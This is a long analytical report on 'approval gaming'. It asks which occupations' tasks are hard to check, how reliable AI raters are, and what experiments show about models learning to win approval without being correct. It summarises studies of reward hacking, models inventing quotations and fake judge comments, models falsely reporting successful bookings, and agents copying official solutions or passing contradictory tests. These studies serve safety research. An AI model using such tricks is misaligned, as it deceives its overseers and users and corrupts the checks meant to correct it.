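Putka and colleagues recommend a standard test for this kind of problem, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. If a method distinguishes two properties, different raters' scores for the same property should agree more closely than one rater's scores for different properties. In a rough version of this test using the published figures, one model's ratings of verification and feedback correlate at 0.92, while different models' overall scores for the same tasks correlate at 0.87 to 0.90. This comparison should favour the models,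 because an average of eight ratings is steadier than a single rating and because the overall scores include the physical tasks, which all the models score at zero. This evidence therefore doesn't support treating the two ratings as separate measurements of delay and checkability.

AI models may still be able to separate the two properties. A fairer test would use a separate request for each property and choose tasks on which the two differ, such as the earlier tax calculation (quick to redo, slow to be audited) and sales forecast (the reverse). If a model rated both tasks correctly on both properties, its ratings would contain some information about delay. Rating the tax calculation as quick on both would suggest that the model was relying on a general association with tax work.

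### Doing the work and judging it

Gan used AI models to rate O*NET tasks on a different property, whether the worker produces something or judges it. Writing, building, computing and operating count as execution, while reviewing, auditing, diagnosing and approving count as evaluation. The score, from 0 to 100, is meant to be independent of how routine the task is. For example, complex surgery is non-routine execution, and checking a document against a fixed standard is routine evaluation.

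Gan's model scored 19,265 task statements on doing versus judging without seeing the occupation titles, and separately rated whether a leading AI model could do each task. Across white-collar occupations, the two scores correlate at −0.35. AI raters can evidently produce distinct scores when they apply separate instructions in separate runs, although it may be easier to distinguish doing and judging from AI capability than to distinguish feedback delay from checkability.

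Four people then scored a random sample of 200 statements without seeing one another's answers or the model's. They disagreed a lot, with any two differing by 23.8 points on average and their scores correlating at 0.52. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of all four. Even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.89, because the disagreement among the four people makes their average imprecise.

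Gan also left out each person in turn and compared that person's scores with the average of the other three. These correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, while the model's correlations with the same averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. The model therefore predicted the others' scores better than any of the four people did. Part of its advantage may come from consistency, as with Goldberg's statistical models of clinicians. The test covers individual tasks, and because its 200 statements came from 180 occupations, it provides little direct evidence about occupation averages.

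Gan combined the database's own survey ratings for items such as evaluating information against standards, monitoring, inspecting and coaching into one measure of evaluation. Among white-collar occupations, this measure correlates at −0.35 with the execution score, which is in the expected direction but far too weak to treat the two as interchangeable. The survey ratings were also more useful for explaining employment growth between 2019 and 2025, so new AI scores don't necessarily improve on old surveys.

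The split could matter for approval gaming because a judgement is often harder to check than a product. Someone can run a program to see whether it works, but checking a loan decision may mean assessing the borrower again. Gan finds that evaluation makes up a relatively large share of the work of underwriters, credit analysts and personal financial advisers, and that AI can do a high share of their tasks. The pension plan belongs in this group.

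The share of evaluation in a job shows what role the human plays, but not how hard the human's verdicts are to check. Gan classes proofreaders' work as relatively routine evaluation, and proofreaders rank second overall in the RL Feasibility Index. When a proofreader judges that a word is misspelled, anyone with a dictionary can check that judgement.

### How AI raters can agree at 0.97 and at 57%

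Two published results on AI raters seem to conflict. In the RL Feasibility Index, occupation scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 correlate at 0.965 to 0.971. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) reports agreement as low as 57% when three leading models applied the 2024 measure of Eloundou and colleagues. The average score for the economy ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, depending on the model.

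Two models' scores can correlate strongly even when the models often disagree on labels. The 2024 measure labels a task 0 if a language model can't halve the time it takes, 0.5 if it can do so with extra software, and 1 if it can do so on its own. Suppose a strict model scores five tasks 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a lenient model scores the same tasks 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. They agree on only two of the five labels, and the lenient model's average is twice the strict model's. But they never rank two tasks in opposite orders, and their scores correlate at 0.80.

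Labels with a sharp cut-off also magnify small differences. If one model estimates that a task would take 48% less time and another estimates 52%, they may give it different labels. A similar difference would barely change an average of eight ten-point ratings. Averaging over an occupation's roughly 20 tasks removes more of the disagreement because the models' errors partly cancel. The correlation between models is 0.87 to 0.90 for single tasks and about 0.97 for occupations.

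Physical work raises these correlations too. Judging from the share of tasks that score zero and the average score of the rest, the physical gate alone accounts for about 80% of the variation in task scores. If two models classified exactly the same tasks as physical but gave unrelated scores to all the others, their scores would still correlate at about 0.8. The real models' scores correlate more strongly than that, even though their physical classifications differ on roughly one task in twenty, so their scores for digital work must also match to some extent. Still, a correlation of 0.97 across all occupations partly reflects how easy it is to identify jobs such as bricklaying as physical, and a ranking of AI outputs would exclude those jobs.

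Across all tasks, the RL Feasibility Index correlates with the 2024 measure at 0.91. Among non-physical tasks, the correlation falls to 0.38, and to −0.10 when the index is compared with the version of the measure that human raters labelled. The two measures cover different properties, so they needn't agree, but the correlation across all tasks overstates how closely they agree on non-physical tasks, which are the ones that matter here.

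It isn't clear how much of the RL index's stability comes from its design and how much from its models, which are newer than those Yin and colleagues used. Its scores still vary somewhat by model, with GLM-5.3 giving non-physical tasks an average of 59.6, compared with about 52 from the other two. If one model scores every domain higher by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the choice of model would change how many domains get an audit under a rule such as "audit every domain that scores below 55".

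The choice of rating model can also change research findings. When Yin and colleagues used different models' scores to estimate AI's effects on the labour market, the individual-level estimates varied 2.4-fold in size. The county-level estimate ranged from significantly negative to positive but not significant, depending on the model. Human raters might not have done much better. When Gan sorted the four human coders' scores into execution, mixed and evaluation, pairs of coders agreed on 58% of tasks on average.

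### Agreement is not accuracy

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that their ratings are accurate, because the models are trained on much of the same text and may reproduce its stereotypes. If most writing about tax work describes it as rule-bound, every model may rate tax errors as quick to surface. In Gan's study, the scores of two independent AI coders correlated at 0.99. Gan treats this as evidence that the scores are reproducible, but not as a substitute for comparing them with human judgement.

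Model and human ratings of an occupation's exposure to language models sometimes differ sharply. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 rated medical transcriptionists at 0.87, while human raters gave them 0.23. Asking another AI model wouldn't show which rating is closer to the truth.

Putka and colleagues suggest running several AI models multiple times each and averaging the results. The spread between runs shows how consistent each model is, and the spread between models shows how much the choice of model matters. They also note that averaging human experts' judgments removes individual errors but not a gap in knowledge that all the experts share. The same limit applies to AI models: if none of them has information on how long errors in pension advice stay hidden, averaging their estimates won't supply it.

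It makes sense to prefer AI raters to people when judging what AI can do, because a person may understand the job or AI but not both. Rating feedback delay and outcome noise doesn't require knowledge of AI. A payroll clerk, for example, can say how soon a mistake in a payslip usually comes to light. O*NET could ask workers this directly in a questionnaire, much as Jaques asked managers, though people who never hear about their mistakes would underestimate the delay.

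Ratings of feedback delay can also be checked against dated records, such as those of malpractice claims, fraud cases and software repairs. If an AI model or a worker ranks these domains by delay in the wrong order, the records can reveal the error, however many other raters agree. Gan points out that no external standard exists for how much of a task is execution rather than evaluation.

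## Do experiments show approval and correctness separating where checking is hard?

Finding out whether training made a system's errors more convincing takes an experiment, because dated records can only show how long errors stay hidden. Researchers who know the right answers train a system to win approval, then compare how often checkers pass its wrong outputs before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, with human checkers and two kinds of tasks.

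### Reading questions and programs

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. The 35 checkers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. The checkers didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

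The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model trained on people's earlier judgements of such arguments and the other using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. This was close to what the checkers did, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

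The false approval rate for reading answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward based on earlier judgements, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The paper's summary gives increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%", which are percentage points. The relative increases are 59% for reading and 62% for programming, so which domain had the larger increase depends on the measure.

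Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. Checkers also became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the reading task, when the reward was based on earlier judgements, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The checkers' written reasons help explain this. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a checker wrote. After training, one wrong program passed all four of a checker's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so checkers found them hard to read and relied on tests instead. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and backed its wrong answers with invented or selective quotations.

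The checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the checkers' mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people check 160 of the 250 questions again. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than before. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and checkers often chose "unsure". So the choice of reward seems to have mattered more than training itself.

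### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this work and found problems in its code. During training on the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could not check the argument against the text.

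The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones and rated 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. If neither the model nor its judge can find the answer, the model has little to gain except by making a better argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the models learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

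They then fixed the setup by switching to a newer base model with room for the full passage (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2), giving both models that passage, and making the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy now rose along with reward during training, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%.

The original researchers replied that the passage was missing by design. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer, so a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates realistic supervision. They also said that many training frameworks cut long inputs, and that they had never rewarded or requested deception. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention these choices and presents its training as standard practice.

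The reply seems to me partly right about human checking, but the comparison is rough. At 250 words a minute, a checker could read about a fifth of the average passage in three minutes, but could choose which fifth to read and search for a suspicious quotation. A hurried person might therefore catch an invented quotation, while a judge that never receives the text could not.

The reanalysis covers only one of the three setups (reading with the Chatbot Arena reward), changed the base model and prompts as well as the passages, and used no new human checkers. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped each program's length, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain that model, and would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there.

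The human results also still hold in one respect, because the checkers had the passages and approved many more of the trained model's wrong answers. The reanalysis casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such a model.

Together, the two studies suggest that withholding the evidence from a judge can make persuasion the winning strategy. In a further experiment in the reanalysis, Chandna and colleagues kept the new base model and prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model evidently needed the passages to learn to answer correctly. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return, so missing evidence alone was not enough to reproduce the original pattern. Either the newer model or the new prompts had already removed the reward hacking, but Chandna and colleagues did not test the two separately.

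However, their definition of reward hacking is narrower than approval gaming. In the original study, approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at 50% is winning approval by something other than being right, but it wouldn't meet their definition. We don't know whether people would have accepted more of that model's wrong answers.

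### Partial observability

The technical name for this problem is partial observability: the checker sees only part of what determines whether an output is right. Its effect on training follows from simple bookkeeping. With every quantity measured as a share of all outputs,

approval − correctness = wrong outputs approved − right outputs rejected

In the invented example that introduced the false approval rate, checkers approved 75 outputs in 100 and 70 were right. The difference of 5 is the 12 wrong outputs they approved minus the 7 right ones they rejected. Training for approval can therefore raise the approval rate by getting more outputs right, getting more wrong outputs approved, or getting fewer right outputs rejected.

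A checker who sees and understands everything relevant makes almost no mistakes, so an AI can raise its approval rate only by giving more correct answers. When evidence is hidden from the checker, the AI can also raise it by getting more wrong answers accepted or fewer right answers rejected. Getting fewer right answers rejected is often harmless, but it can take effort away from the work itself.

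The cleanest test would hold the outputs fixed and vary only what the judge can see. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) uses this kind of design. One AI model argues for a wrong answer, and a judge looks for manipulation under three conditions: knowing which answers are right and wrong, having only the source material, or having neither. The study treats the last condition as a lower bound on detection.

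### A judge with the whole problem in front of it

Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because a judge can be gamed even when it sees everything. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the full problem and written solution. The researchers knew the correct final answers but used them only for measurement.

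Accuracy rose to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. The trained model had learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and insert comments written as if they came from the judge. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

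The judge in this experiment had the information but lacked skill and thoroughness. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the model it was judging soon did better. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, gaming began sooner. This suggests that a ranking should have separate columns for checker expertise, time spent on a check, and whether the evidence is available.

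It also shows that the domain alone predicts little about whether a model will game approval. Mathematics has some of the best checks of any domain, and a program comparing final answers would have caught every wrong one here. The same model reached about 77% when it was trained on the same problems with that program as its reward, and only the checker had changed.

Two attempted remedies made things worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster gaming than showing it one, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. This is a little worrying, since most RLHF relies on comparisons. Making the model set out its solution in numbered steps also lowered accuracy.

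Debate worked better. A second copy of the model criticised each solution and earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose to about 75%, and accuracy stayed there for much longer. The critic also had to be restrained. Without a word limit it won almost every time by writing at length, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations from the solution. When the researchers instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned only slowly, although a version trained to classify solutions as right or wrong did well. The model could apparently learn to recognise wrong answers more easily than it could learn to show a weak judge that they were wrong.

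Training for a fallible judge's approval can still make a system more accurate for a while, which is a reason to be less pessimistic. Kenton and colleagues instructed some models to give wrong answers, but training for the judge's approval overrode the instruction. The models' accuracy rose to nearly the usual peak, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win approval. In a domain without known answers, however, nobody would see when such improvement stopped.

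### Training on what users like

Unlike paid checkers, who at least try to find errors, users mostly report whether they were satisfied, often before they could tell whether the answer was right. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users in four settings.

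The booking setting is a clear case of partial observability, because a user who asks for a flight can't see the assistant's booking tool. When the tool returns an error, users tend to give a thumbs-down if the assistant admits it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. A traveller would discover the lie by the time they reached the airport, but the feedback would already have been used in training.

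In two other settings, nothing about the answer was hidden, but users' approval was still a poor guide to what was good for them. Users who wanted support for a harmful habit gave good ratings to a model that encouraged them, and users with strong political opinions rewarded agreement. More evidence about the answer might not change these ratings.

Williams and colleagues also made the exploitable users rare. When only 2% of simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their described personality and behaved normally with everyone else. The average false approval rate could stay low despite this targeting. For example, if checkers approved 10% of wrong outputs for 98 users in 100 and 90% for the other two, the average would be 11.6%, assuming both groups received wrong outputs equally often.

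Filtering out bad examples with a second AI model had mixed effects. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model began discouraging users from booking, which the filter was less likely to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

Other language models simulated all of these users, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. The experiment shows that models learn to exploit such weaknesses during training when they exist. It doesn't show how common the weaknesses are among real people or in which domains they occur.

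### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides large-scale evidence from real people. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. The researchers compared people's opinions before and after the conversation, on a 100-point scale, and assessed the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made.

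The methods that made models more persuasive also consistently made their claims less accurate. This result doesn't measure false approval, though, because political opinions have no correct answers.

One of these methods closely resembles approval training. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion, generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. With this method, a small model that could run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o.

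Prompting worked the same way. Telling models to supply facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Conversations in the study lasted about nine minutes on average, which works out to roughly one claim every 20 seconds. Nobody could look up every claim in that time, so a model can make checking harder just by making more claims.

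The trade-off may arise because a model that has to produce 25 supporting facts runs out of good ones, not because false claims persuade better than true ones. In either case, a person who judges the conversation by how well informed it sounds would not be rewarding accuracy.

Post-training affected persuasion more than model size did. Ten times as much computing power was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point on average. This small effect contrasts with the targeting Williams and colleagues observed, but their model singled out a few unusually responsive users, while the political study averaged over everyone.

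### Do harder-to-check tasks let more errors through?

None of these experiments trained a system in several domains and compared the results on one scale. The closest study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), is older and involved no new training. It tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest of them from 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about the size and location of cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. People then judged whether the models' answers were correct.

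If people supervised well, there would be a safe region of easy questions where models rarely fail and people catch the failures. Zhou and colleagues found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. They attribute this to how simple those answers are to check. Anagrams, like the earlier word puzzle, are hard to solve but easy to check. Questions about cities, science and practical jobs had no safe region, even at low difficulty.

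People could tell when a question was difficult, but they were not much more suspicious of the answers and still accepted wrong ones. Most participants were not experts, so the study can't separate the effect of task difficulty from that of checkers' lack of knowledge. It also found that earlier models often failed to give any usable answer, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers. That change gives checkers more wrong answers to approve, so false approvals increase even if checkers are no more gullible than before.

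Among the 2026 studies, *Grounded but Not Immune* comes closest to comparing domains on one measure. It gave AI judges tools and a full record of another system's work, then added a single cue from a supposed earlier screening and measured the share of correct verdicts that the cue overturned. The cue overturned some correct verdicts on every dataset, but a smaller share for software fixes with runnable tests than for tasks such as managing files. This fits the idea that judges are harder to persuade in domains where work is easier to check. However, the study did not measure checkability directly, and the datasets may differ in many other ways.

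Some parts of the same piece of work can also be harder to check than others. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined AI agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An AI judge assessing whether the agent had completed the task correctly passed 39.9% of the episodes that people had failed and failed only 1.8% of those they had passed. None of the four automated evaluators agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had followed company policy more than a rule that always answers "compliant" would. People also found policy compliance hard to judge.

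People overseeing AI agents also miss errors that produce no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked with a coding agent whose outputs were correct, visibly broken or silently defective. They were often highly confident while missing the silent defects, because they either ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defects or misread the signs.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way to display an agent's steps. People spent less time finding errors and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A domain's verification cost could therefore fall without reducing its false approval rate.

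Seeing a model's answer first may lead checkers to accept it when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped when the model was right but not when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer didn't show this pattern.

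*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a large effect of this sort in a task where people chose which legal provision an illegal online post had broken. When the AI was wrong, people chose correctly 46.0% of the time if it gave a conventional explanation, and 74.0% of the time with an "evaluative" design, which aims to help people weigh the options rather than accept a recommendation. Both groups did the same task, so the 28-point gap came entirely from how the help was presented.

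Experts can miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound ratings. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

### The rates side by side

The table lists the false approval rates, including the earlier one for competition mathematics. Dashes mark rows where a time limit is not part of the comparison.

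| Domain | Checker | Time allowed | False approval rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading questions, reward from earlier judgements | Experienced readers | 3 minutes | 41.0% before training, 65.1% after | Wen and colleagues |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Experienced readers | 3 minutes | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | Wen and colleagues |
| Programming problems | Students who know Python | 10 minutes | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | Wen and colleagues |
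| Simulated customer service | AI judge | – | 39.9% | *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* |
| Competition mathematics | AI checker | – | 33.6% | *Checking the Checkers* |
| Ratings of teaching videos | Experts | – | 56% of planted errors not flagged | *EduPanel* |
| Legal provisions for online posts | Study participants | – | At most 54.0% with conventional explanations, 26.0% with the evaluative design | *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* |

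Comparisons within a row are the safest, because each "before" and "after" pair covers the same questions, the same kind of checker and the same time limit. The two legal figures can also be compared with each other, but they are upper limits, because some people may have rejected the AI's wrong provision and then chosen another wrong one.

The two reading rows are roughly comparable. They share a starting model, but its false approval rate is 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other because each row includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after that row's training. Each rate is based on about 100 wrong answers, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. The difference between the 24-point rise in reading and the 18-point rise in programming could also easily be chance.

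The reading and programming experiments differ in almost everything else too, including the reward, the time limit and whether checkers could run tests, so the table doesn't show that reading is easier to game. The rates for AI judges and for planted errors come from outputs that nobody had trained against those checkers. Those rates are therefore more like the "before" figures, and they don't show how much higher they would go under training.

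## Do the least checkable domains fail first?

The simplest forecast is that approval gaming will appear first in the domains with the worst feedback and last in those with the best. It would appear early in pension advice, where outcomes are slow and noisy and good checkers are scarce. It would appear much later in bug fixing, and last, if at all, in writing sorting functions.

The earlier toy model gives this forecast some support, since persuasive errors are more likely to pass a weak check and less likely to be exposed when outcomes are slow to appear. But the forecast assumes that developers train AI equally hard in every domain and that people use the checks they have. Testing it requires records of where gaming has started, and most existing records come from domains where errors are easy to see.

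### Training goes where checks are cheap

Some answers, such as a finished sudoku, are much easier to check than to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei builds on this to propose the "verifier's law", which holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions for verifiability, and a bug fix with a test suite meets them much better than a pension plan does.

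| Condition | What it requires | Bug fix with a test suite | Ten-year pension plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Mostly | Partly, since clients differ in how much risk they want |
| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | Yes | No |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | Yes | No |
| Low noise | The verdict closely tracks quality | Only as far as the tests reach | No |
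| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions | Yes, by the share of tests passed | No |

"Noise" here means any mismatch between the verdict and the quality of the work, so it covers a test that misses a bug as well as bad luck in the market.

Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists similar conditions. A model must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. He expects AI to improve fastest on tasks that meet these conditions and to lag on creative and strategic work.

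Wei and Karpathy both predict where AI will become good at the work, but their lists are also relevant to where it will game approval. The speed and scale of verification determine how hard a developer can train a system, and low noise determines what the training teaches. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A program can measure watching time exactly, but a system trained on it will learn to keep people watching whether or not the videos do them any good.

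So the most exposed domain may be one that meets the conditions for speed and scale but not for low noise. Developers may do little training aimed at a domain that meets none of these conditions, like much of the work near the bottom of the RL Feasibility Index. A model's wrong outputs there would then be mostly honest errors, along with any habits of flattery it picked up from training on other tasks.

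People can easily underestimate how noisy a check is. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly, but a layperson who sees the photos load can't tell whether the site exposes its users' passwords. The open-source records showed that even professional developers can miss security flaws for years.

### Rubrics bring the pressure to medicine and law

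Work that no program could mark used to be partly protected from gaming, because developers had no easy way to score it for training. Rubrics have weakened that protection. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers, most of them from 2025, that used rubric scores as the training reward for questions in medicine, science and the humanities. Other researchers wrote rubrics for benchmarks in law, finance, consulting and general writing, but developers can train on this kind of work too. For example, a developer who has a rubric and an AI judge for legal memos can use them to train a model to write those memos.

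Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions, using an AI judge's rubric marks as the reward. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs substantially more to run. A panel of three leading models then re-marked the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

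With the cheap judge, the share of new credit that the panel unanimously considered undeserved rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the cheap judge improved at first and then lost a quarter of that gain.

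The judges' mistakes were ordinary. In about a third of them, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit to an answer that had only one. In about a fifth, the judge gave credit to an answer that mentioned the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The cheaper judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the better one, but the mix of mistake types was almost the same.

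This experiment also allows a rare comparison of two domains with the same starting model, training settings and measure. Before training, the cheap judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. Science, where the check was weaker, had the higher share of undeserved credit at both the start and the end, consistent with the simple forecast. But the share grew by 26 points in medicine and only 12 in science, so a forecast of a larger rise in science would have been wrong. Each setting had only one training run, and the panel consisted of AI models that may make the same mistakes as the judges.

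A better judge doesn't help with anything the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the better judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher than the original's for completeness, almost one point lower for factual correctness and nearly three points lower for conciseness.

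The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. A rubric for pension plans would probably include points for a table of fees and a paragraph on inflation, and a plan could contain both but still be based on an assumed 12% annual return on shares. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights.

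A flaw in a judge also has no effect on training until the model discovers it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge, which let them reproduce the exploitation reliably and see when it began. They analysed how easily a model discovers each bias and how far it can then exploit it. Ranking domains by feedback delay, noise and verification cost leaves out how easily a model discovers flaws, which could affect the order in which gaming appears.

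Developers are also working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts. If these remedies work better in some domains than in others, they will change the order in which domains fail too.

### Cheap tests with gaps in them

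Programming has had automatic checks for much longer than law or medicine, and models exploit them often. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed various benchmarks. AI judges read the record of each attempt and confirmed exploitation only if they found a concrete trick that bore on the grade and evidence that the model had knowingly chosen it. The table gives the results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects.

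| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with confirmed exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Luo and colleagues call these figures descriptive because the models did not all run under the same conditions. Some may have had easier access to the answers than others, so the sharp fall in the newest models does not necessarily mean that they are more honest. The rates also cover only tasks that a model passed, so if a model stops using a trick, it may fail the task, which then drops out of the comparison. This explains only a small part of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks in Fable 5.1's row.

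The most common trick was to find the official solution in the project's history and copy it. That isn't quite approval gaming, because the copied code works. But the score misleadingly suggests that the model could fix a bug nobody had fixed before.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes closer to measuring approval gaming. Its tasks contain tests that contradict the written instructions, so any program that passes violates the instructions. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

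Other tests give very different rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found rates from 20.8% to 76.1%, with five of seven agents above 50%. Prompting the agents to pay attention to validity lowered the rate by only about 6 points. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used text games, found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behavior in another.

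The rate can vary just as much for a single model within programming. Fable 5 exploited 73% of the tasks compared on SWE-Bench Pro but only 1.5% on Terminal-Bench, which also consists of computing tasks. Luo and colleagues recount that METR found OpenAI's o3 gamed 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because the model could see how the first calculated scores. A single rank for "programming" would hide these differences of 40-fold or more, which seem to depend on what each test leaves exposed.

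Programming may be gamed early because its outputs can be checked so many times. A complete check never rewards a wrong output, whatever it costs. But among incomplete checks, an expensive one that misses many errors can go ungamed for longer than a cheap one that misses few. Suppose a developer spends $10,000 on checking in each of two domains. That pays for 10 million runs of a program's tests at a tenth of a cent each, but only 116 expert reviews at $86 each, the average in GDPval.

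Now suppose the model stumbles on a trick that fools the tests once in 100,000 attempts, and on one that fools the experts once in 200. The experts are fooled 500 times as often per attempt, but the model makes so many more programming attempts that training would reward the programming trick about 100 times on average and the other about 0.6 times. The model would probably learn to game the tests first, because it might never be rewarded for fooling the experts.

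Developers seldom train directly on $86 reviews. They use a limited number of expert judgements to build a reward model or a rubric, which can then mark millions of outputs cheaply. Even a domain where expert review is expensive then has a cheap check, though one that lets some bad outputs through. If volume matters as much as this example suggests, the next domains to watch are those that have just gained a cheap automatic grader, rather than those with the slowest outcomes.

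### Cheap checks that nobody makes

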